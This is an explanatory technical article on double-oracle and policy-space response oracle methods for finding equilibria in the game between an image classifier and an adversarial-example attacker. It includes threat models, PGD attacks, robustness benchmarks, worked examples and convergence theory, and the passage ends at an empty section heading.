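# Double-oracle and population-based methods for computing attack-defense equilibria in robust perception

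## The classifier and its attacker as players in a game

Double oracle and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are methods for approximately solving two-player games that have too many options to list. Both start with a few options for each player, solve that small game, and then add each player's best response to that solution as a new option. Researchers have applied them to the game between an image classifier and an attacker who alters its input images. The attacker tries to increase the errors that the defender tries to reduce, and each player's best choice depends on what the other does.

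### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a trained network classified correctly and, keeping the network's weights fixed, used an optimizer to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label. They found one for every network and every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see.

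Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified. Adversarial examples also carry over between networks. A separate network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the images that Szegedy and colleagues built to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. So an attacker may sometimes be able to fool several classifiers with one altered image.

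NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained classifier but not its training data.

A claim that a classifier is robust is meaningful only with a threat model, which states what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, let the attacker choose any input within a distance ε of the original. For images, the usual distance is the maximum norm (ℓ∞), the largest change to any single colour value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a perturbation budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps at once. The budget is a rough proxy for changes a person would not notice. A sticker on a road sign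 or a small rotation of the image can easily exceed the 8/255 limit while leaving the content obvious.

The standard assumption is that the attacker is white-box, which NIST defines as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers assume it to test against the worst case, and because a defense that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. When a defense picks a classifier at random for each input, the white-box attacker knows the candidates and their probabilities but not which one is picked.

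### Adversarial risk

Once there is a threat model, the quantity that the two players fight over has an exact definition. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give it for a single classifier, in essence, as

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the classifier's weights, (x, y) an input and its true label, d the distance, and ℓ the loss, which is 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. For each image, the attacker chooses the worst altered copy within the budget. Averaging the loss on these copies over all images gives the adversarial risk, which is the classifier's error rate when every input has been changed in the worst permitted way.

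A mixed defense is a set of classifiers with probabilities μ, from which the defender draws one at random for each input. Its adversarial risk is

$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(\theta,x',y)\big]\Big]$$

The maximum is outside the average over classifiers because the attacker moves before the draw. The attacker must submit one altered image without knowing which classifier will receive it, so the best choice is the image that fools the largest share of the mixture. If the order were reversed, the attacker could tailor the image to the classifier drawn. The mixture's risk would then be the average of its members' risks, and mixing could never beat the best member. Suppose two classifiers can each be fooled by some altered copy of an image, but no single copy fools both. An even mixture then fails on that image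 half the time under the correct formula, and always under the reversed one. How often real networks differ in this way is an empirical question.

### The standard attack and the standard defense

For a large network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in practice, so researchers approximate it. Their usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the common yardstick. One step is

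$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. It uses the gradient to determine whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss L, then moves the value by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π brings any value that exceeds the budget back within it, and the cycle repeats. L is usually cross-entropy, a smooth substitute for the right-or-wrong loss, which has no useful gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step of this kind.

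Mądry and colleagues tested whether such a crude hill-climb gets near the true maximum by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated, much higher peaks might exist that gradient methods do not find.

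Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. In effect, this minimizes the adversarial risk, with PGD in place of the maximum and the training loss in place of the error count. Danskin's theorem supports the procedure when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, and Mądry and colleagues based their case on the observation that the loss on attacked images kept falling during training.

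Their test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, used a budget of 8/255. Their network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 50.0% on images altered by seven-step PGD, the attack it had trained against, and 45.8% when PGD took twenty steps.

### Robust accuracy is a measurement

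The last two figures are robust accuracies for the same network, meaning the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The number fell because the attack improved. When an attack fails on an image, another altered copy within the budget may still fool the classifier. Robust accuracy on a given set of test images can therefore overstate, but never understate, how well the classifier would do against a perfect attacker.

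Weak attacks can greatly overstate a classifier's robustness. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack and ran it on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One cause they found is that when a network is extremely confident in its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. They divided the outputs of one such published CIFAR-10 model by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, and PGD, which had been nearly useless against it, worked. More recent defenses still score higher under weak attacks than under strong ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that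 one fast training method has 51.31% robust accuracy under fifty-step PGD at 8/255, but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defenses by their AutoAttack score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on it for the 8/255 budget, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images, where the best ordinary classifier scores 99.50%. After about a decade of work, the strongest listed defense still fails on roughly a quarter of the test images under changes that most people would hardly notice. A certificate would prove mathematically that no change within the budget alters the prediction for a given image, but the leaderboard's scores provide no such proof.

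### A small game, solved by hand

The strength of an attack or a defense depends on the opponent it faces. In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM and raised its error rate from 2.6% to 98.3%. They retrained the classifier on the altered images, and its error on those images fell to 1.5%. Then they computed a new attack against the retrained classifier, and it succeeded again.

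The defender and the attacker play a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, because every error counts for the attacker and against the defender. A pure strategy is a single option, such as a particular classifier for the defender or a particular rule for altering each image for the attacker. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, from which the player draws one at the moment of play.

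Meunier and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. Inputs are points on a line. Half of the data are blue and lie at 0. The other half are red and split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. Classifier A labels points left of −1/2 red and all others blue, while classifier B labels points right of 1/2 red and all others blue.

Whichever classifier he faces, the attacker should push the red points to 0, where both answer "blue". That alone produces an error rate of 1/2. With the blue points he has a choice, since moving them left fools A and moving them right fools B. The error rates are:

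| | Blue points move left | Blue points move right |
|---|---|---|
| Defender uses A | 1 | 1/2 |
| Defender uses B | 1/2 | 1 |

If the defender commits to A, an attacker who knows this moves the blue points left and the classifier is always wrong. Committing to B is just as bad. The lowest worst-case error the defender can achieve with a pure strategy, the pure minimax, is therefore 1. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can pick the better classifier against that attack and keep the error to 1/2, so each player does better by moving second.

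A defender who picks classifier A or B with equal probability has an error rate of 3/4 whether the attacker moves the blue points left or right. An attacker who moves them left or right with equal probability causes the same error rate against either classifier. Neither player can then do better by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and its error rate of 3/4 is the value of the game. In every finite zero-sum game, the defender's and attacker's best guarantees coincide when both can randomize, and a linear program finds them. Meunier and colleagues proved a similar result for the full game of adversarial examples. If the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, the two guarantees coincide and approximate equilibria always exist, although an exactly optimal randomized defense may not.

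The value 3/4 holds only while the defender is limited to A and B. A third classifier that answers "blue" everywhere gets every red point wrong and every blue point right whatever the attacker does, so its error rate is 1/2, lower than the 3/4 from the coin toss between A and B. The defender cannot do better than 1/2, because the attacker can move all the points to 0, where red and blue are indistinguishable. The equilibrium of a small table can thus be quite far from the equilibrium of the larger game if the table lacks a good option, and double oracle works by searching for missing options.

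### Why nobody can write the table down

Researchers on spam and intrusion detection had earlier built games that they could solve exactly. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, trace this work back to a model by Dalvi and colleagues in which each side adapts only once. Their own game has a finite list of attack patterns, and they compute all of its equilibria. In equilibrium, the defender randomizes over a small set of simple threshold rules.

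Even finite games grow quickly. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021), the defender may use any rule that sorts messages into spam and not spam, so the number of classifiers is 2 raised to the number of possible messages. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible messages and about 10³⁰⁸ classifiers. Roussillon and Loiseau avoid this growth by proving that the equilibrium needs only threshold rules with a few parameters. Their proof uses a payoff that depends only on how likely the defender is to flag each message, and it has no evident counterpart for photographs and neural networks.

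For image classifiers, the payoff table has infinitely many rows and columns. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an attack is a point in a continuous space with that many dimensions. Even if values can change only in steps of 1/255, a perturbation limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each value, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered copies of a single image, and a pure strategy for the attacker chooses one copy for every image he might meet. A defense is a setting of millions of continuous weights. Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation, because each new row requires training a network and each entry in it requires attacking every test image. Any practical method has to work with a few rows and columns and some way of choosing which ones to add.

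## The double oracle method, step by step

Double oracle uses best responses to select which rows and columns to add. McMahan, Gordon and Blum devised it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for a robot crossing a mapped building while an opponent's hidden sensors watch parts of it. The robot's pure strategies are paths and the opponent's are sensor placements. The payoff is the cost of the path, which grows with its length and the time it spends in view of a sensor. There are too many paths to list, but for any fixed sensor placement a standard shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the lowest-cost one.

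The game between a classifier and its attacker has the same structure. The full table is too large to write out, but each player faces an ordinary optimization problem when the other's strategy is fixed. Against a fixed defense, the attacker looks for the altered images that cause the most errors, which PGD does approximately. Against a fixed mix of attacks, the defender looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the attacked images, which is roughly what training does. A procedure that solves such a problem is called an oracle, and "double" means that each player has one. McMahan and colleagues also describe a single-oracle version, which lists every option of one player and searches only for the other's. It works when the opponent has a few dozen sensor placements, but an attacker with 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered copies of each image has too many options to list.

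The guarantees that follow assume exact oracles. For neural networks neither PGD nor training is exact.

### One round

Let R(f, a) be the error rate of classifier f under attack a, where an attack is a rule that assigns one altered copy to every input. The method keeps a short list of classifiers and a short list of attacks, together with the table of R for every pair. It can start with one of each, chosen arbitrarily. Each round then has four steps:

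1. Solve the restricted game. This gives a mixture p over the listed classifiers and a mixture q over the listed attacks.
2. Find the attacker's best response to p, searching every attack that the threat model allows.
3. Find the defender's best response to q, searching every classifier that the defender could build.
4. If neither best response improves on the current solution, stop. Otherwise add them to the lists, fill in the new row and column of the table, and start again.

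A linear program takes care of the first step. With m classifiers and n attacks on the lists, the defender's program is

$$\min_{p,\,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\,R(f_i,a_j)\le v\ \ (j=1,\dots,n),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i=1,\qquad p_i\ge 0$$

Each of the first n constraints belongs to one listed attack and keeps the mixture's average error under that attack to at most v. Pushing v as low as the constraints permit gives the mixture with the lowest worst-case error against the listed attacks. The attacker's program is the mirror image:

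$$\max_{q,\,w}\; w\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{n}q_j\,R(f_i,a_j)\ge w\ \ (i=1,\dots,m),\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n}q_j=1,\qquad q_j\ge 0$$

The two programs are dual, as *Using Double Oracle Algorithm for Classification of Adversarial Actions* (Šilhavý, 2019) explains. They have the same optimal value, and solving one also solves the other. If the defender's mixture does better than v against an attack, that attack's constraint has slack and the attack gets probability zero in q.

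These programs stay small because each round adds at most one row and one column. In the robot experiments, solving them took negligible time, while the shortest-path oracle took at least 90% of the total time.

### What each round proves

Every round also gives a lower and an upper bound on the value of the full game, even though the method has looked at only a tiny part of it. Let V be that value and let R(p, a) stand for the average error of the mixture p under attack a. By definition V is the lowest worst-case error that any mixture can achieve. The current mixture is just one candidate, so its own worst case cannot be lower than V:

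$$V=\min_{p}\max_{a}R(p,a)\;\le\;\max_{a}R(p_t,a)=\overline{v}_t$$

The right-hand side is the error that the attacker's best response causes in round t. If the attacker's oracle searches the whole threat model, this error is the adversarial risk of the current mixed defense.

The lower bound comes from the attacker's side. Because both players may randomize, V is also the highest error rate that an attacker can force with a mixture he has to commit to first. The current attack mix is one candidate for that, so

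$$V=\max_{q}\min_{f}R(f,q)\;\ge\;\min_{f}R(f,q_t)=\underline{v}_t$$

The right-hand side is the error rate of the defender's best response. It is a lower bound on the error rate the defender can achieve against this attack mix, because no classifier he could build does better, and so no mixture of classifiers does either.

The restricted game's predicted error rate, R(p_t, q_t), always lies between the two bounds. The upper bound exceeds it by the amount the attacker would gain by switching to a best response, and the lower bound is below it by the amount the defender would gain by doing the same. The gap between the bounds is therefore the exploitability of the current pair of strategies. McMahan and colleagues suggest stopping when this gap falls below some tolerance ε. At that point each player could gain at most ε by switching, so the pair is an ε-equilibrium.

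### A run by hand

The three-point example, with blue points at 0 and red points at −1 and 1, is small enough to follow round by round. Classifier A labels points red only to the left of −1/2, and classifier B only to the right of 1/2. Meunier and colleagues do not run double oracle on it, so the run below is a new calculation from their numbers.

The run adds a third option to the attacker's two earlier ones, which is to leave the inputs alone. The error rates are now:

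| | No change | Blue points left | Blue points right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Classifier B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The attacker's oracle may return any permitted move, while the defender's oracle can return only A or B. The run starts with A on the defender's list and "no change" on the attacker's.

In round 1, the restricted game has one entry, 1/4. The attacker's best response to A is to send the blue points left, which makes every answer wrong, so the upper bound is 1. On unchanged inputs, A and B both err a quarter of the time, so the lower bound is 1/4. In this run, the defender's oracle breaks the tie by returning A, which is already on the list.

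In round 2 the attacker has two options and plays "left", which gives a restricted value of 1. The defender's best response to "left" is B, which has an error rate of 1/2, so the bounds are 1/2 and 1. In round 3 the defender has both classifiers and picks B, which errs on half the inputs under "left" and on a quarter without an attack, so the restricted value falls to 1/2. The attacker's oracle then returns "right", which makes B err on every input, as "left" did to A, and the upper bound is still 1.

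Round 4 has two classifiers and three attacks. If A has probability p, the defender's program is to minimize v subject to

$$\tfrac14\le v,\qquad p+\tfrac12(1-p)\le v,\qquad \tfrac12\,p+(1-p)\le v$$

The first constraint does not bind. The other two allow the smallest v where they are equal, at p = 1/2, so v = 3/4. This is the equilibrium already found by hand. No permitted attack gets above 3/4 against the even mixture, because a blue point can fool only one classifier at a time, and neither classifier gets below 3/4 against an equal mixture of "left" and "right". The upper and lower bounds are now equal, so the algorithm stops.

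| Round | Classifiers | Attacks | Restricted value | Lower and upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no change | 1/4 | 1/4 and 1 |
| 2 | A | no change, left | 1 | 1/2 and 1 |
| 3 | A, B | no change, left | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1 |
| 4 | A, B | no change, left, right | 3/4 | 3/4 and 3/4 |

The bounds indicate how close the run is to finishing, but the restricted value, which jumps from 1/4 to 1 to 1/2 to 3/4, does not. The run would have been one round shorter if the oracle had broken the tie in round 1 by returning B.

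### The same run with a third classifier

Suppose the defender's oracle can also return the classifier that answers "blue" everywhere, whose error rate is 1/2 under every attack. (This extension is also added here, not taken from Meunier and colleagues.) In round 4, this third classifier is the defender's best response to the even mixture of "left" and "right". The lower bound drops from 3/4 to 1/2, so the gap stays open, and the defender adds the classifier to its list. In round 5, the defender always plays it, no attack can raise its error above 1/2, and the bounds meet at 1/2.

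If the defender can build any classifier, the lower bound in round 4 drops even further, to 0. When the attacker mixes "left" and "right" equally, the blue points are at −1 and 1 and the red ones are at 0, so a classifier that labels points near 0 red and all others blue makes no mistakes. The value of the game is still 1/2, which the attacker can guarantee by moving every point to 0.

So the lower bound of 3/4 was wrong for the larger game because the defender's oracle was limited. The upper bound of 3/4 was correct because the attacker's oracle had searched every permitted move, and the even mixture of A and B does have an adversarial risk of 3/4. An attacker's oracle that misses attacks makes the upper bound too low, so the defense looks safer than it is.

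### Finite games: it always ends, but not always soon

McMahan and colleagues prove that the method ends at an exact equilibrium when each player has finitely many options. Every round that does not stop adds at least one new option, so the method must eventually stop. If neither oracle returns anything new, the attacker's best response is already on his list. The linear program ensures that no listed attack does better than the restricted value, so the upper bound equals that value. The same reasoning for the defender shows that the lower bound equals it too, so neither player can gain by switching.

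*CAP-DO* (2026), which uses a learned model to propose the starting options, writes out the implied limit on the number of additions:

$$N_{\max}\le\big(|D|-|D_0|\big)+\big(|A|-|A_0|\big)$$

D and A are the full sets of defenses and attacks, and D₀ and A₀ are the starting lists. The run with two classifiers and three attacks added all three strategies missing from its starting lists. The method would be pointless if every run did this, because it is then slower than solving the full game directly, as McMahan and colleagues note.

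Double oracle did much better than that on their robot problem, needing between 14 and 47 rounds across seven versions. The largest version that they also solved directly, with a single linear program for the whole game, took 8,713 seconds that way and 18.3 seconds with double oracle. They attribute part of this difference to the direct solver running short of memory, but double oracle was also clearly faster on the small problems. Most paths never entered the lists, because a path that takes the robot far out of its way or in a circle is rarely a best response.

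Other games have no such shortcut. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs games on which the method is extremely slow. In its "bigger-number game", two players each name a whole number below some limit. The player with the bigger number scores 1, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one. Both should name the biggest number allowed. If both lists start with only 0, the best response is 1, since winning by one scores double. The restricted game then has its equilibrium at 1, the best response to that is 2, and the lists grow by one number per round until they reach the top. A random starting point does not help much, because on average it skips only some of these rounds.

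The number of rounds is thus proportional to the number of options, although the solution is a single pure strategy. Zhang and Sandholm also show that a game with a short description can have a very large number of options. For example, a player who makes twenty yes-or-no choices can select any of about a million numbers.

The bounds also don't show when the run is close to finishing. In every round before the last, each player could gain 2 by switching, so the gap stays at 4 until the final round, when it falls to 0. The value of the restricted game is 0 throughout. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) describes a different stopping rule as more common in practice. It ends the run when the value of the restricted game changes by less than some threshold between rounds. On the bigger-number game, that rule would stop the run almost immediately, with both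 players naming one of the smallest numbers. Computing the gap takes no more work than computing the change in value, because double oracle already computes the best responses.

The method has a milder problem with a second game by Zhang and Sandholm, in which one player picks a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium has to spread its probability over a huge number of strings, so the method needs exponentially many rounds to find one. But it gets within 1/t of equilibrium after about 2t rounds, which is a useful rate.

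Zhang and Sandholm report that, in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in games far too large to enumerate. Why practical games take far fewer rounds than the worst case is not well understood. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) still describes bounding the number of rounds for general games as challenging.

Some variants come with a rate, at the price of a quantity that nobody knows in advance. Online Double Oracle does not solve the restricted game exactly. It adjusts the probabilities a little after each learning step and lowers those of options that have been doing badly. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, give its rate as

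$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\ln k}{T}}\right)$$

where T is the number of learning steps and k is the length of the longer list at the end. Halving the error bound takes four times as many steps if k stays the same, but the formula does nothing to keep k small. Their own variant gives each newly added option the probability it would have had if it had been on the list from the start. That is cheap to compute, because an option's total past loss is just its loss against the opponent's average strategy multiplied by the number of steps. In tests on matrix games and card games, a version that discounts old losses came closer to equilibrium within a fixed number of steps than Online Double Oracle did.

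### Infinitely many options

An attacker who can change colour values continuously has infinitely many options, as does a defender who can set weights continuously, so the counting argument fails for them. Kasl (2020), in *Strategic Games in Adversarial Classification Problems*, tried double oracle on a continuous game in which a detector has to tell attackers from ordinary users, and noted that no exact proof supported this. Kasl and three co-authors supplied the proof in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020).

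Their theorem assumes that each player's set of options is compact, which for lists of numbers means that the set is bounded and contains its own edge. It also assumes that the payoff is a continuous function of both players' choices, so that a small enough change in either choice changes the payoff as little as one likes. Under these assumptions, and with exact best responses, double oracle takes finitely many rounds to reach an ε-equilibrium for every tolerance ε above zero, with both players mixing over finitely many options. With a tolerance of zero, the method may run forever and the mixtures may jump back and forth between several equally good solutions, but the limit of any convergent subsequence of them is an equilibrium.

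If the run never stopped, it would add infinitely many best responses from a bounded set, so eventually a new one would be very close to an option already on the list. By continuity, the two would have almost the same payoff against any strategy of the opponent. The linear program has already taken the older option into account, so that option offers no gain over the current solution, and the new one offers almost none. The same happens on the opponent's side, so the gap drops below ε.

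One of their test games shows how few options an equilibrium may need. Player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, both between −1 and 1, and player 1 receives

$$u(x,y)=5xy-2x^2-2xy^2-y$$

At equilibrium, player 1 always picks 0.2, player 2 picks 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22, and the value is −0.48. Putting x = 0.2 into the formula gives −0.08 − 0.4y², which reaches its minimum of −0.48 at y = 1 and y = −1, so player 2 has no reason to pick anything else. Double oracle found this solution much faster than fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's average past play.

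The theorem gives no convergence rate, and Adam and colleagues leave that question open. They also note that the gap goes to zero but need not shrink in every round. A run that is cut short should therefore return the mixture from the round with the lowest upper bound, which may not be the last round. The starting lists can also greatly affect the speed. In a game about dividing an army among three battlefields, starting from the three allocations that put the whole army on one battlefield led to much faster convergence than a random start.

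Kroupa and Votroubek (2021), in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games*, extended the result to any number of players and to games that are not zero-sum, such as those where false alarms harm the defender but don't matter to the attacker. They explicitly assume that every player can solve the best-response problem to global optimality, which is demanding. Adam and colleagues could do this in their examples. They checked every point of a fine grid for one-dimensional games, and for the battlefield game they rewrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, which existing solvers can solve exactly.

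A grid with 100 steps in each of 3,072 colour values has 100^3,072 points, which is far too many to search. Šilhavý ran into an early form of this problem when he tested double oracle on small synthetic detection problems, some with only two or three dimensions. He used a trained decision tree, support vector machine or neural network as the defender's approximate best response. The method converged, but the computing time grew fast with the number of dimensions.

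### Error rates jump, training losses do not

The game between a classifier and its attacker can meet the compactness assumption. For a fixed set of N images, an attack is a list of 3,072 × N colour values, each within 8/255 of its original, and the set of all such lists is compact. The set of possible classifier weights is also compact if the defender caps their size.

Continuity fails when the payoff is the error rate. As the blue points in the three-point example move left from 0, classifier A's error rate stays constant until they reach −1/2, where A's answer flips and the error rate jumps by 1/2. Moving the classifier's threshold past a data point also makes the error rate jump, as does a tiny change to the weights of a neural network that has an image on its decision boundary.

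The first consequence is that a best response may not exist. Šilhavý gives the simplest case, in which a single player picks a number x from 0 to 1 and receives x, or 0 if x is exactly 1. No choice is best, because any number below 1 is worse than some larger number that is also below 1, and picking 1 gives 0.

In the adversarial game, this difficulty affects only the defender. Meunier and colleagues count an input exactly on the decision boundary as an error, so the attacker always has a worst altered copy to choose. The defender does not always have a best classifier. Suppose all the blue points lie at 0, the red points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each colour makes up half of the data. The defender picks a threshold t and answers "red" above it. For any t above zero, the error rate is t/2, since the defender misclassifies only the red points below the threshold. Lowering t always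 helps until t = 0, where the blue points sit on the boundary and count as errors, and the error rate jumps to 1/2. Meunier and colleagues prove that an optimal mixed defense exists if the set of weights is compact and the loss never jumps up when the weights reach a limit. This example violates the second condition. The defender can still get as close to zero error as he likes, so near-best responses exist and the value of the game is well defined.

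The second consequence is that the convergence proof no longer applies, because it relied on neighbouring options having similar payoffs, and two classifiers with almost identical weights may have quite different error rates on the attacked images. Compact strategy sets alone do not guarantee convergence. For example, suppose the bigger-number game is extended to every whole number, with the number n placed at the point 1 − 1/(n+1) on a line and the end point 1 added as an option that loses to every number. The set is now compact, but the payoff jumps at the end point, and double oracle keeps adding larger numbers forever while the gap stays at 4. Unlike the adversarial game, this game has no value, so it does not show that double oracle would fail on error rates, but it does show that the theorem's continuity assumption cannot simply be dropped.

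Strictly speaking, the game is finite on a computer, because stored images have 256 levels per colour value and weights have finite precision. The proof for finite games therefore applies, but it limits the number of rounds only by the number of possible networks and attacks, which is too large to be useful for planning.

The other solution is to change the payoff to cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a network assigns to the true class. Cross-entropy is continuous in the input and the weights if the network's activation functions are continuous, as the common ones are. If the weights are also bounded and the set of images is fixed, the theorem of Adam and colleagues covers the game in which the attacker raises the average loss and the defender lowers it.

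That game is related to the one about errors but differs from it. When a classifier is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. Dividing a mixed defense's worst-case average loss by 0.69 therefore gives an upper bound on its adversarial risk. For example, a worst-case loss of 0.2 means that the attacker causes errors on at most 29% of inputs. The bound is loose and often useless, though. A ten-class network that spreads its probability evenly over the classes has a loss of 2.30, which gives a bound above 300%. A defense with the lowest possible worst-case loss also doesn't necessarily have the fewest errors. Meunier and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no convex loss, including cross-entropy, can be a good substitute for the error count when an adversary chooses the inputs. A run on the loss can therefore converge, as the theorem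 guarantees, and still return a mixture that makes more errors than another mixture would, so the error rates need to be measured separately afterwards.

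## Policy-space response oracles and other population methods

Double oracle assumes that each player can find a true best response and look up exact payoffs, but in most large games neither is possible. A poker strategy, for example, has to specify a move for every combination of cards and bets, and there are too many such strategies to search. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that trains a neural network to approximate each best response. A policy is a rule that picks a move in every situation, and in PSRO each policy is usually a trained network.

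### What PSRO changes

Like double oracle, PSRO repeatedly weights the listed options, adds a response for each player and extends the payoff table. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang et al., 2024) describes PSRO as generalizing double oracle in three ways.

PSRO computes approximate best responses. To train one, it freezes the networks on the opponent's list, draws one of them at the start of every practice game, and lets the new network learn by trial and error. Since the opponents are frozen, the learner faces an ordinary single-player problem. Any other search procedure, including an attack algorithm such as PGD, can replace this training.

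The payoffs are estimates too. PSRO plays each new network against everything on the opponent's list and averages the results. *DO-GAN* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this with image generators. One network produces images, another is trained to tell them from real photographs, and each entry in the payoff table is a loss measured on a few batches of data. An error rate measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, so the solver may give one classifier more weight than another because of which images were sampled.

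Finally, the rule that weights the opponents is a free choice. Lanctot and colleagues call this rule the meta-strategy solver. It takes the payoff table and returns the probability with which the learner meets each listed opponent. Several older methods turn out to be PSRO with a particular rule:

| Weight on the listed opponents | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All on the newest | Alternating best responses |
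| Equal on all | Fictitious play |
| The Nash equilibrium of the restricted game | Double oracle |

With the Nash rule, PSRO converges in finite games, as double oracle does. The oracle can be inexact, as long as it has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. But this guarantee applies only in the very long run, and in a large game a run usually stops when training no longer finds an improvement, even though a better response may still exist. The measured exploitability is then only a lower bound on the true exploitability, as Bighashdel and colleagues point out.

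### Going in circles, and how a population stops it

Putting all the weight on the newest opponent can make play cycle, as the three-point example shows. Classifier A has an error rate of 1 when the attacker moves the blue points left and 1/2 when he moves them right. For classifier B, these error rates are reversed. Suppose the defender starts with A. The attacker responds with "left", the defender switches to B, the attacker switches to "right", and the defender returns to A. The error rate alternates between 1 and 1/2 forever. Every move is a best response to the opponent's last one, yet the error rate is 1 after each of the attacker's turns.

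Fictitious play does better because each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far. In a new calculation, both players start with A and "left", move at the same time, and keep their last choice in a tie. Their choices still cycle, but the cycles get longer, and the shares of A and B move towards one half. After 21 rounds the defender has played A 15 times and B 6 times. A defender who picks A or B at random in those proportions has a worst-case error rate of 0.857. After 111 rounds the rate is 0.797, compared with an equilibrium value of 0.75. Both rates are from moments when the defender's record is most lopsided, where the excess over equilibrium shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

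Double oracle reaches exactly 0.75 once both classifiers and both moves are on the lists. Going back to an old option no longer helps, because the restricted game already accounts for it, so the cycle ends once the lists contain every option in it. This can require long lists. In rock-paper-scissors, as Lanctot and colleagues note, the only equilibrium uses all three options, so double oracle has to find them all.

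Networks trained against a single opponent also learn the habits of that opponent. Lanctot and colleagues measured this in pairs of agents trained together to play laser tag in a small grid world. On one map, agents paired with their training partners scored 30.44 points on average, while agents paired across separate training runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34%. On a larger map the loss was 72%. A parallel version of PSRO reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15%.

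*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the same effect in security. It simulates a defender and a stealthy attacker who fight over control of a computer resource. Defenders trained with PSRO earned an average reward of 31 against a pool of scripted opponents, compared with 23 for defenders trained by alternating best responses. Against opponents left out of training, the rewards were 32 and 14. Each player's moves reduce its own reward, so the game is not zero-sum and the equilibrium guarantees do not carry over.

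The Nash rule often gives some listed opponents a probability of zero, and the next response may then play badly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tried rules that keep a minimum probability on every opponent. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, exploitability was lowest when they spread 40% of the probability evenly over the list, but 10% worked better for beating fixed, weaker players. In the same test, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of a neural version of fictitious play, but levelled off at a higher value.

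### Where adversarial training fits

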